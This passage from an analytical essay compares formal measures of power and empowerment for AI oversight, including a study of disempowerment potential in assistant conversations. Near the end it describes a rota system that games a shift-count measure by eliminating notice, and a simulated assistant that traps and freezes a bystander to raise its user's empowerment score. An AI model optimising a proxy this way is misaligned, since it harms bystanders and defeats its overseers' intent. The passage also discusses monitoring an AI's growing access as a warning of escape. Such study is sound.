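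Several of these conditions, such as the one on unreachable goals, are nearly uncontroversial, but reliability preference is not. Suppose someone has an even chance of attaining each of two goals, and a change raises one chance to 0.7 and lowers the other to 0.3. Under this condition, the person has gained power. Someone who wants to keep a reasonable chance of attaining each goal might say the person has lost power.

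In 2025, Heitzig and Potham used the same formula and called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", though they noted that it made power add up across independent situations. In 2026 they made this additivity an axiom and derived the logarithm from it. The measure did not change, but a reader who dislikes the logarithm now knows which axiom to dispute.

### Person One and Person Two again

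Person One can reach the library or the pool for certain, and Person Two's taxi takes him to whichever of four places he asks for 75% of the time. Suppose that each destination is one goal and ignore delay. (Strictly, the measure should also include a goal that the starting place satisfies, but Heitzig and Potham leave this out of their own one-step comparison with empowerment.)

Person One has two scores of 1, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Person Two has four scores of 0.75. If ζ is 2, he has log₂ (4 × 0.75²) = log₂ 2.25, or about 1.17 bits. If ζ is 3, he has log₂ (4 × 0.75³) = log₂ 1.69, or about 0.75 bits. He has more power than she does when ζ is below about 2.41 and less when it is above, and all seven conditions hold in both cases.

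Heitzig and Potham argue that ζ should be 2. Suppose a person has k possible outcomes. If they can bring about whichever one they choose, they have log₂ k bits. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If chance picks the outcome, with each equally likely whatever they do, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is negative. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as nature being all-powerful and the person powerless, and suggest that its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above zero, which is true only if ζ is 2. They add that setting ζ to 2 gives the measure simpler links with information theory.

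It isn't obvious why a person's power should have this symmetry. If Person Two's driver ignored him and picked one of the four places at random, this measure would give him −2 bits with ζ at 2 and −4 bits with ζ at 3. If the driver ignored him and always went to the library, it would give him 0 bits. His empowerment would be zero in both cases, because nothing he does would make any difference. Someone who agrees that he has no power in either case has no reason to care whether the scale is symmetrical around zero.

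The pragmatic choice can also reverse the ranking. The conditions on the scores would equally allow a rule that gives a goal a score of 0.75², or about 0.56, when the person reaches it in one step with probability 0.75. With ζ still at 2, Person Two would then have only about 0.34 bits.

The choice of goals can also change who ranks as more powerful. If we combine the theatre and the concert hall into a single goal, "a show", Person Two's three scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.83, since a driver who misses the theatre sometimes ends up at the concert hall. With ζ at 2 he has about 0.86 bits and falls behind Person One. Neutrality requires that all goals count equally, but it doesn't determine what counts as one goal. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals could distort the measure, because some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest using every possible state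 as a goal, but someone still has to decide how to divide the world into states.

### The parameters they call normative

Heitzig and Potham go on to combine the power of many people over time, since the measure is meant to guide a robot. They describe six of the resulting parameters as normative, which means that setting them expresses a view about what ought to happen:

- the person's discount factor, which sets how much less a goal counts if it takes longer to attain;
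- the reliability parameter ζ;
- a parameter for how strongly to protect the people with least power;
- the robot's discount factor, which weighs people's power now against their power later;
- a parameter for how much to avoid ups and downs in power over time;
- a parameter for how much to avoid uncertainty about future power.

The parameter that protects the least powerful, ξ, shows how much these settings can matter. Total power is

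P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is the power of person h. Suppose that two nurses have 1 bit each, and a change to the rota system would take away the first nurse's bit but give the second nurse more options. If ξ is 1, no gain to the second nurse, however large, can make up for the loss. If ξ is 0.5, raising her to just over 2.5 bits is enough. If ξ is 3, even unlimited gains to seven other nurses would not make up for one nurse's lost bit. The axioms require only that ξ be greater than zero. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong protection may seem extreme, but think that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

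At two other points, the axioms leave three possible forms of the measure, and Heitzig and Potham choose among them based on how they want the robot to behave. They pick one form that encourages it to even out people's power over time and another that encourages it to reduce uncertainty. These are sensible aims, but someone willing to take a risk to give people much more power later could accept every axiom and choose differently.

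A person who objects to Person Two's score therefore has to say whether they object to neutrality, the list of goals, the value of ζ or something else, rather than just calling the formula arbitrary. Others can then test that objection on simpler cases. This helps because people who disagree about a formula may find that they agree on six conditions out of seven. The hospital's managers, for instance, would reject neutrality in a measure of the AI system's power, while a designer whose robot serves patients might insist on it. The managers and the designer could accept every step of Heitzig and Potham's proof and still need different measures.

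## Comparisons on which the measures agree

Some pairs come out the same way whatever the managers and the designer decide about ζ, the list of goals or the prior. Suppose that Person Three can walk to the library, the pool or the theatre and, like Person One, always arrives. Here are her figures beside those of the other two, under the settings used so far:

| Measure and setting | Person One | Person Two | Person Three |
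|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, every place has a random reward between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| POWER, the same, but both shows are worth 0 | 0.667 | 0.53 | 0.667 |
| POWER, one place in four is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| POWER, one place in four is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2, in bits | 1 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
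| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 3, in bits | 1 | 0.75 | 1.58 |

Person Two is ahead of Person One in three rows and behind in four. Person Two can try to go to two more places than Person One but is not certain to arrive. Person Three is never behind Person One, because she can do everything Person One can and also go to the theatre.

### Every future and every goal

The dominance order puts this in general terms, and Oberman gives it an exact form. Take a policy π that starts from position s, and record how the person's discounted time divides among states and actions:

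f(s′, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the person is in state s′ and takes action a at step t).

This record is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and its entries add up to 1. If Ana goes straight to the library with γ = 0.9, she spends 0.1 of her discounted time in the hallway and 0.9 in the library. If she tries the sticking garden door until it opens, she spends about 0.18 in the hallway and 0.82 in the garden. Multiplying each share by Ana's reward for that place and adding the results gives 0.72 for the library policy and 0.82 for the garden policy, the same values as before.

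Let F(s) be the set of occupancy measures, or futures, that a person in position s could produce. Position s has at least as much power as position s′ if F(s) contains everything in F(s′). This is the case exactly when a person in s can do at least as well as a person in s′ for every possible goal. If F(s) contains F(s′), the person in s can always copy the other's best future. If s lacks some future that s′ offers, there is a goal for which that future is better than everything s offers. Such a goal always exists because a person can randomise between policies, which makes F(s) convex, and because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the shares in its occupancy measure.

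Economists have a parallel result for rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a rule for allocating school places. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, define a person's menu as the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her own report. They compare rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Her menu under one such rule always includes her menu under a second if and only if the first rule always leaves her at least as well off, whatever she and everyone else prefer. The comparison has to cover every preference she might have, because a citizen without a vote may get everything she wants when the majority happens to agree with her, but would do worse than a voter if her preferences were different.

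Oberman's definition needs a small change before it can compare people in different places. It starts counting at step 0, so it includes where the person is now. If the goal is to be in Ben's hallway, Ben achieves it at once, while Ana, in her own hallway, needs at least one step. She therefore doesn't dominate him, even though she can reach every room he can. For the same reason, the definition can't rank any two different states in a model. Turner and colleagues subtracted the reward for the current state from POWER for a similar reason. The comparisons below avoid the problem by counting from step 1. This change doesn't affect Oberman's own theorem, because it compares a person with herself in the same place.

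### What the agreement amounts to

A single-number measure is *monotone* if it never assigns a lower number to a larger set of futures. Oberman claims that monotone measures conflict only over unranked pairs, which follows almost directly from this definition. The substantial question is which measures are monotone, and Oberman counts POWER and empowerment among them.

The measures agree only in that no monotone measure ranks Person One above Person Three. The two tie in two rows of the table, because those priors give Person Three no benefit from being able to reach the theatre. The measures also disagree about the size of her lead. She has 12.5% more POWER than Person One under the first prior, but 58% more empowerment.

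There is a similar test for voting power. One member dominates another if putting the first in the second's place never makes a winning group lose and sometimes makes a losing group win. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) argues that any measure of the power conferred by the voting rule alone should respect this ranking. On the hospital's committee, the nurse and the pharmacist lose without the director, but they would win if he replaced either of them. He therefore dominates both, and the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices both rank him first, though by different margins. In Napel's example with two panels, where the indices rank a doctor and a nurse in opposite orders, neither dominates the other. A group of two doctors, the chair and one nurse wins, but it would lose if a second nurse replaced a doctor or if a third doctor replaced the nurse.

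Oberman uses the order to compare a person before and after she comes to rely on an adviser. Suppose the chance that she acts on its recommendation, rather than on her own plan, rises from 20% to 50%. He proves that, whatever her goal, the result she can guarantee falls or stays the same. In his smallest example, she chooses in each round between a valued task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser recommends the easy one. She can guarantee 0.8 a round before the rise and 0.5 after it. He assumes that the adviser could recommend anything she might have done anyway, and that her own plan doesn't depend on what it recommends.

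We can reach this conclusion without weighting her goals, but only if we measure power by what she can guarantee. Anyone who counts reliable help as part of a person's power would reject that measure.

### How many pairs stay unranked

The order does not rank Person One and Person Two. Person One is certain to reach the library but has no chance of reaching the theatre, while Person Two has a 0.75 chance of reaching whichever of the two is his goal. Even if his taxi driver could take him to any of a thousand places and got it right 99.9% of the time, he would not dominate her, because she would still do slightly better when the library is the goal.

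A hospital system that can do anything in the building except switch itself off does not dominate a system that is permanently off, because the second system does better at the goal of being off. Oberman accepts that many pairs are unranked, and that the order therefore can't supply a score or an alarm threshold.

The order leaves some pairs unranked because any goal, however odd, can block a ranking. Excluding some goals would let it rank more pairs. If we count only goals that value the library and the pool and place no value on either show, Person One dominates Person Two. But excluding the other goals means deciding that the shows don't matter, which is the kind of judgment the order was meant to avoid.

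Turner and colleagues keep every goal but do not require one position's futures to include all of another's. They require only that it contain a *copy* of them, meaning a set of futures that matches the other position's once some states are swapped for others. A system that can settle in any of three rooms has a copy of the switched-off system's only future, since staying in one room has the same form as staying off. They prove that the position containing the copy has at least as much POWER for most priors, where "most" is defined by counting rearrangements, the definition Thorstad attacked. The method ranks more pairs than full inclusion does because it treats futures in different states as interchangeable, but a person who cares which room the system settles in may not.

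### Outcomes and wishes

Any ranking depends on which outcomes the model distinguishes. Person Three does not dominate Person Two, because only Person Two can get to the concert hall. If the model counts both the theatre and the concert hall as "a show", she does dominate him. Both can then reach the library, the pool or a show, but she always gets to the one she chooses, while he risks ending up in the wrong one.

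Merging outcomes never reverses a ranking in the more detailed model, but two different ways of merging can produce opposite rankings. Suppose one nurse can choose between day and night shifts but always works on Ward 1, and another always works days but can choose between Ward 1 and Ward 2. In a database that lists only shift times, the first nurse has two options and the second has only one of them, so the first dominates. In a database that lists only wards, the second dominates. Every monotone measure would be consistent with the ranking in each database, but this agreement would result from the omitted detail, since neither nurse dominates the other when both details are recorded.

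Basteck and Lojkine use a principled rule, under which two outcomes count as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. The result therefore depends on which preferences we assume she might have. If the managers assume that no nurse could care which ward she works on, assignments that differ only in the ward count as the same outcome.

A model can also make too many distinctions. If it treats arriving on foot and arriving by bicycle as different outcomes, and Person Three cycles, she no longer dominates Person One, because someone might most want to go for a walk.

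The order also misses changes in what Ana wants, whichever outcomes we choose in the world outside her head. If an assistant talks her out of wanting the garden, F stays the same, so every monotone measure assigns her the same power as before. Lukes would say that the assistant may have exercised power over her in the most effective way there is. Polsby, who wanted claims about power to rest on what people say and do, might accept the measures' result. The agreement among the measures therefore favours one side of an old dispute about power.

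In his model, Oberman identifies Dahl's account of power with the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and Bachrach and Baratz's with the shrinking of what she can guarantee. He leaves Lukes's shaping of wants, which he describes as "hands free and aim moved", for future work. Making Ana's wishes part of each state still wouldn't show a loss, because the order would leave her positions before and after the persuasion unranked. Before it, she could reach only futures in which she wants the garden, and after it, only futures in which she doesn't.

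### When more options hurt

The dominance order also assumes that an extra option never makes anyone less powerful. This is true of someone who always picks the option that suits their goal, but people make mistakes, and having more options gives them more ways to choose badly.

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A robot decides how many options, k, to offer a person, and each option achieves a different goal. In their model, the option that fits her goal has weight e^β and each of the others has weight 1, where β measures her rationality. She picks the right one with probability

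p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Leaving delay aside, each of the k goals has a score of p, so her goal-attainment power is log₂ (k × p^ζ). If β = 2 (so e^β is about 7.39) and ζ = 2, then with 6 options she picks the right one 60% of the time and has about 1.09 bits. With 20 options she picks the right one only 28% of the time and has about 0.65 bits, nearly the same as the 0.63 bits she has with 2 options.

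To find the best size, we can maximise the natural logarithm of k × p^ζ. Apart from a constant, this is

ln k − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1).

An extra option adds 1/k to the first term and takes about ζ/(e^β + k − 1) away through the second. The two balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

In the example, where ζ is 2, the best number of options is about 6.4, and 6 is slightly better than 7. With more than 40 options, her power is below zero, so she has less power than someone with no choice. If ζ is 3, the best number is 3.

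The menu of 20 includes the menu of 6, so the dominance order ranks it higher, while goal-attainment power ranks it lower. Goal-attainment power isn't monotone when people choose imperfectly. Oberman says that his analysis could use Heitzig and Potham's measures as long as they are monotone, and that condition fails here.

One could redefine the order to count only what the person would actually achieve. Going from 6 options to 20 would then cut her chance of attaining each of the original six goals from 60% to 28%, but raise her chance of attaining each of the other fourteen from 0 to 28%, so the order would no longer rank the two menus. Person Three would also no longer dominate Person One, because with β = 2 Person Three's chance of getting to the library when she wants to would be 79%, compared with 88% for Person One.

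How much a long menu hurts a diner is partly an empirical question. Heitzig and Potham's formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all the options, but a regular customer may know six dishes and never read the rest of the menu. Experiments could show which description fits, but not whether a person's own mistakes should count against her power or only against how well she uses it.

The assumption that another permission adds power is safer for capable AI systems than for people. With β = 10 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 22,000 options, so a system that rarely picks the wrong action almost always gains power from one more permission on this measure too.

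### What people can still dispute about a ranked pair

Suppose the hospital's AI system receives one more password and keeps every ability it had. The nurses and the managers may weight its abilities differently, but neither group can find a goal that the system is now less able to achieve. Lukes argued that comparing power requires judging which effects matter more, but this comparison doesn't require that judgment. He also accepted that someone who can bring about every outcome that another can, and more, has more power. So not all comparisons of power are essentially contested.

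The nurses and managers could still disagree about whether the extra password matters, since the dominance order permits a tie, and about whether the system now has too much power. They could also disagree about which outcomes to tell apart, which must be settled before the order can be applied. If the password opens records that the system could already read through another program, the managers may say that nothing has changed, while the nurses may care that the system can now read them without leaving a trace in the log.

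Changes that only add abilities are probably uncommon. If the system gains the password and loses permission to cancel leave on the same day, neither its old nor its new position ranks above the other, and the managers can't say whether its power has grown without weighing one ability against the other.

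## Choosing a measure for a purpose, and who chooses

If the hospital's managers want an early warning that the AI system is escaping control, the password it gained matters more than the permission to cancel leave that it lost, because the password may help it get round other limits. For that use, its power has risen. Its power has fallen if they want to show the nurses how much the system controls their working lives, because the lost permission then matters more. A pluralist about measures accepts both answers, and holds that people should decide what they want a measure for before choosing the one that serves that use best.

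This extends Morriss's three contexts from the word "power" to formulas. It also concedes a good deal to Lukes, since a pluralist can agree that weights express values and that no weighting is correct for everybody. But once people have chosen a use, evidence can show that a measure is unsuitable for it. If the early-warning figure stayed flat while the system took over an administrator's account, the managers would have to replace it, whatever their values.

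### An adviser and the person it advises

Oberman needed to describe the relationship between a person and an AI system that can only give advice. He thought one measure couldn't do this. For the person, the question is what they can still secure. For the adviser, it is how far it could push events off the course they would otherwise take, and there the ability to wreck things should count as power. He set four conditions:

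- *No prior.* The measure doesn't depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- *Steering, not luck.* It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, however good or bad the available outcomes happen to be.
- *Calibration.* It is exactly zero when the adviser's messages have no effect. When the person follows every message, it equals the power of an agent that acts directly.
- *Support for a loss figure.* Subtraction gives the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they attain now.

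Both of his measures meet the first two conditions. The adviser's measure supplies the calibration, and the person's supplies the loss figure.

Oberman defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. He defines the adviser's power as the most that the adviser's messages could change the distribution of the person's discounted time over states and actions, compared with no messages. He measures this change by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

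In his example of the valued task and the easy one, a person who follows the adviser half the time can guarantee 0.5 a round. The adviser can raise the share of rounds she spends on the easy task from 0 to 0.5, so its power is also 0.5.

The two figures don't always mirror each other. Suppose she walks to work by the river and would be just as happy to walk through the park. An adviser she follows half the time could send her through the park on half her walks, so its power is again 0.5. She has lost nothing by her own preferences, though she would have lost something if she had a different goal, such as always seeing the river.

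Oberman's worst case rests on a normative commitment, Pettit's idea of freedom, and the example of a kind adviser shows how much depends on it. Suppose the adviser always recommends the task she would have chosen anyway. Her results are as good as ever, and Oberman's loss figure, which gives a helpful adviser credit, is zero. But her guarantee is still only 0.5, because she could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind. Someone who cares about how people's lives actually go will choose the loss figure, while someone who shares Pettit's view will choose the guarantee.

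Oberman lists further drawbacks of his definitions. Total variation treats a trivial change and a catastrophic one the same if they are equally probable. The loss figure always uses what the person could do alone at the start as its baseline, although unassisted skills fade with disuse.

### Loss of power in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with an AI assistant could disempower people. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant they studied. For privacy reasons they could analyse only single conversations, so they defined a kind of disempowerment that might show up in one. They call a person *situationally disempowered* insofar as the person holds false beliefs about the world, makes value judgments that don't reflect what they really care about, or acts against their own values.

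Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

In the last case, the person could still have written a comment of their own. Sharma and colleagues accept this, because their definition concerns outcomes and not capacities. Lukes had come to regard power as a capacity, and nearly all the formal measures are measures of capacity. The two approaches can give opposite results. Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered if they lose the skill of navigating by the stars but gain satellite navigation. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find the route without the assistant, has lost power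 by Oberman's definition even if every direction is right. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts from their own values is situationally empowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but would score low on any measure of reachable futures.

The definition also covers changes in what a person wants, which Oberman leaves for later work. If an assistant talked Ana out of wanting the garden, her reachable futures would stay the same, but she would be disempowered on this definition if the new judgment didn't fit her deeper values. Those values are hard to find out, a problem close to Polsby's old complaint about real interests. Sharma and colleagues admit that transcripts seldom show them, so their study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation creates an opening for one of the three kinds of loss. A doctor has such potential over a patient because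 the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient loses anything depends on what the doctor does.

They applied this to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer, though both occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

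They also looked for signs that the loss had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret something later may never return to tell the assistant. Users' own ratings were a poor guide, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

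The ratings deserve some caution. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues don't present their figures as precise, and they expect the figures to differ for other companies' assistants.

Sharma and colleagues openly build values into their measure. They hold that each person must discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, however well-intentioned it is. A conversation rates "none" for value judgments if the assistant helps the user clarify what they think and offers several perspectives. It rates "severe" if the user systematically hands their moral judgment over to the assistant. A believer who thinks moral questions have authoritative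 answers might say that following a trusted ruling is how she lives by her values. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself, but their scale would still record a potential for disempowerment.

The screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, on the ground that an assistant should not empower harmful aims. This is a judgment about whose power matters, though most people would approve of it. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality condition, which counts every goal equally, would not allow this exclusion.

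### Figures for policy

Governments and campaigners are more likely to ask whether whole groups are gaining power over others. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a regular public report on this in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They argue that democracies depend on institutions that spread power, and that well-known indices, such as the Human Development Index, have changed what policymakers pay attention to.

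Their definition, from a textbook by Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, treats power as a relation among human actors in which the wants of some affect what others do, in a direction consistent with those wants. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because of the request, the father has negative power under Dahl's 1957 formula but no power under this definition, which settles that old dispute by stipulation. An AI system can't have power under this definition either, because it isn't a human actor. The index would record what the company that makes the hospital's system can get the hospital to do.

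For each pair of groups, such as technology companies and universities, the index would describe six things: the resources behind the power, the means of using them, the range of behaviour affected, how much the probability of that behaviour changes, and the costs to each side. Kim and colleagues think no single number could capture a company's total power over everyone else, because one group might have better resources and another better means, and these may not be comparable. The researchers would publish profiles and a written report alongside the scores. The index is still a design, and they haven't collected the data for it. They say it wouldn't treat equal power as the target, since governments, for example, should arguably have more power over regulation than companies do.

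Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, have the narrower aim of deciding which dangerous scenarios most need prevention. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. In their account, extreme concentration requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that those who acquire it use it to severely disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

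On this definition, power doesn't count as extreme concentration, however great it is, if nobody has yet used it against the majority. Stead and Hobbs say that three companies control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. A follower of Pettit might say those companies already dominate anyone they could cut off at will. Stead and Hobbs would first ask whether the companies had done so. That makes sense for ranking harms by severity, but it would be a poor test for deciding when to limit a company's access.

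A formal measure can also be designed around a particular danger. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) introduces "power-intelligence", a formal model of an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. An AI system counts as dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and is in circumstances, such as competition, that might give it a reason to harm others. The model is intended for assessing risks to humanity's survival, so it does not need to measure everyday forms of power, such as a nurse's power over her shifts.

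Suppose a nurse uses an assistant for her letters to patients and follows half of its recommendations without checking. It always recommends what she would have written anyway. The company that makes it wants her to use it more each month, and she does. The definitions describe her position differently:

| Definition | What it implies about the nurse |
|---|---|
| Oberman's guarantee | She has lost power, because she could not be sure of good letters if the assistant changed |
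| Oberman's loss figure | She has lost nothing, because her letters are as good as before |
| Sharma and colleagues' disempowerment | None, if she believes nothing false and the letters say what she means |
| Kim and colleagues' power between groups | The company has some power over her if its wishes led her to use the assistant more |
| Stead and Hobbs' extreme concentration | None, because nobody has disempowered most people |

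A pluralist sees no contradiction here. Each line answers a question that somebody has reason to ask, and nobody needs to add them up.

### Whether the dispute has only moved

The pluralist's advice assumes that somebody is entitled to choose the purpose. The hospital's managers and nurses want the evening figure for opposed purposes, and telling each group to choose a measure for its own purpose doesn't settle which figure the program should print. The political dispute has moved from the word "power" to what the figure should be used for.

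The nurses may be free to produce their own figure, but only the managers can read the system's logs. AI developers have a similar advantage. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could repeat the study on other assistants, but a union or university would still need millions of private conversations to do so. If a company never studies how its assistant affects people, outsiders may have only anecdotes to support a complaint. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power, because it keeps a grievance from reaching the point of decision.

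People also use figures for purposes other than the one that justified them. A company could quote the rate of one in 1,300 as evidence that assistants hardly ever weaken people. Ratings of single conversations can't show that, because reliance may build up over a year of conversations that each look harmless. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats choices about measurement as a form of governance. In the public sector, decisions about how to measure things are often implicit, and they shape policy.

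Moving the dispute from what power is to what we should monitor may still be worthwhile. There is no procedure for answering the first question, and a hospital committee could not sensibly decide it by vote. But committees routinely decide questions such as whether to monitor a system's access to passwords, its control over shifts, or both. People who disagree with the decision can accept it as binding without agreeing that the other side has understood power correctly. Whether they should accept it depends on who took part and whether the participants could see what they were deciding.

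### Making each step open to dispute

Social scientists have methods for measuring ideas such as democracy and social class. Jacobs and Wallach brought these methods to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They call fairness an essentially contested construct. A *construct* is an idea that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disagreements about fairness formulas are about values. Presenting these disagreements as mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people the computer systems affect.

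The remedy is to separate disagreements about a concept from disagreements about how to measure it. People can agree on what monthly income means, for example, and still measure it wrongly. Human Rights Watch found this in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's pay over a rolling month, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose money they needed.

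In other cases the definition is the problem. A program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition leaves out people who commit crimes without being arrested and includes innocent people who are arrested. More accurate arrest records would not resolve a disagreement about the definition.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the method to AI systems that generate text and images. They adapt four levels from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier: everything people associate with an idea, one explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. People can then argue about the definition without understanding the instruments.

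At the hospital, the first level would be whatever the staff mean by the system's power over nurses. Suppose the explicit definition is the number of times a week the system changes a nurse's shift without her agreement. The instrument is a search of the system's log, and the measurement is the number the search returns. In one week the system makes 40 changes, 25 of them with the nurses' agreement, so the figure should be 15. The search returns 12 because the log misses changes made during the nightly backup, an error a technician can correct. A nurse might also object that five of the 15 changes came with less than a day's notice and should count double, which would make the figure 20. She would be disputing the definition, which she can do without reading any code.

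Wallach and colleagues also hold that people can judge a measure's validity only in light of the reasons for using it, so they must re-examine it before using it in a new setting. This rule would stop a company from using a rate for single conversations to describe reliance over a year. Such re-examination is not yet common practice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that people who evaluate AI systems have paid limited attention to whether their tests measure what they claim to.

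### Trying several measures

A group that can't agree on weights can check whether its conclusion depends on them. Suppose the staff score the system from 0 to 10 for its access to records, its control over shifts and its control over leave. In a month, access rises from 4 to 7 and shifts from 6 to 7, while leave falls from 5 to 4. If the weights *a*, *s* and *l* add up to 1, the total changes by

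3*a* + *s* − *l*.

The managers' weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so they find that the system's power rose by 1.8. The nurses' weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so they find that it fell by 0.2. The total falls only if *l* is greater than 3*a* + *s*, which requires leave to have more than half the weight. Everyone who gives leave less than half must therefore agree that the system's power rose. The two groups still disagree, but they now know that they are arguing about whether leave matters more than everything else put together.

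Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*, and it is one of the ten steps in the handbook on indices that Kim and colleagues propose to follow. A conclusion supported by the dominance order is the extreme case, because it holds for every monotone measure. Most conclusions will hold only for some range of weights, and measuring the size of that range requires another prior. Here the total rises for seven-eighths of all possible weightings if every weighting is equally likely. But that assumption counts a weighting that many nurses favour no more than one that nobody favours, and most of the weightings may have no supporters on the staff.

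A low correlation between measures can also mislead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists *convergent validity* among the marks of a good measure, meaning that its results correlate with other measurements of the same idea. Two measures of how often the system changes shifts should correlate in this way. But Oberman's guarantee and Sharma and colleagues' ratings concern different kinds of loss, so a low correlation between them would not count against either.

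### Who takes part

Kim and colleagues leave the content of their index to a panel, which would choose the groups to compare, the indicators and the sources of data. They recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's replies and answer again, until the answers stop changing. Anonymity matters here because the participants have power over one another. For example, a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a company's engineer in a meeting.

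If Lukes is right, the answers may stop changing while the panel is still divided. Landlords and tenants could end ten rounds with two stable positions, and the organisers would have to publish both or choose one. The organisers also choose the panel, which Kim and colleagues think is arguably the most important step. Starting from the organisers' own contacts can fill a panel with people who think alike, so Kim and colleagues would correct the balance in a second round of recruitment, but someone still has to decide what a balanced panel is.

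The hospital could follow the same procedure and let the nurses help write the definition, or it could leave the choice to the committee that approves the system's permissions. On that committee, no measure could pass without the medical director's vote, and the head nurse's vote would change the result in only one of the four ways the other two members could vote.

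## What happens when an AI system optimises the chosen measure

Suppose the committee agrees on a measure of the nurses' power, and the managers then tell the rota system to maximise that measure. This is the hardest case for the pluralist, because a measure that describes the nurses' position well can stop doing so once a capable system searches for whatever raises it.

### How the part left out gets lost

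The hospital's planners have ten hours a week to improve the rota. Each hour they spend arranging cover gives a nurse one more shift to choose from, and each hour they spend planning ahead gives her one more day's notice. A choice she hears about too late is no use to her, so she judges her control over her week by multiplying the number of shifts by the days of notice, but the committee's measure counts only the shifts.

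The measure works while people run the rota. The planners split their time evenly between shift choice and notice, because nurses complain when either falls short. When the planners had six hours, a nurse had 3 shifts to choose from and 3 days' notice, a product of 9. With ten hours, she has 5 shifts and 5 days' notice, a product of 25. The measure rose from 3 to 5, and her control also rose.

Then the rota system takes over allocating the ten hours. Each hour it moves from planning ahead to arranging cover raises the measure by one, so it moves them all. The measure has doubled, but the nurse now has 10 shifts to choose from and no notice, so the product of the two is 0. The measure had tracked her control only because the planners also cared about notice, which the system does not take into account.

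This happens if the two things compete for the same hours and the system controls those hours. The committee could add notice to the measure, but only if it knew that notice was missing.

### An assistant and a bystander

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested assistants whose score counted one person's empowerment but not another's. In a small simulated grid, a user and a bystander each try to touch a key and then reach a goal square. Each earns a separate reward, and both can stand on the goal square at once, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants. It learns by trial and error to raise an estimate of the user's empowerment.

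On one map the assistant learned to push a box aside in a way that shut the bystander in a hallway, and it never pulled the box back. The user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have done just as well if the assistant had moved out of the way. Unlike the system in the rota example, which sacrificed notice in order to gain something, the assistant gained nothing by shutting the bystander in, but doing so did not lower its score.

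The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it had no body and could move any box on the map. In a fourth version the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues repeated each test with three other scores, such as the number of positions the user could reach, and all four scores led to the same harm.

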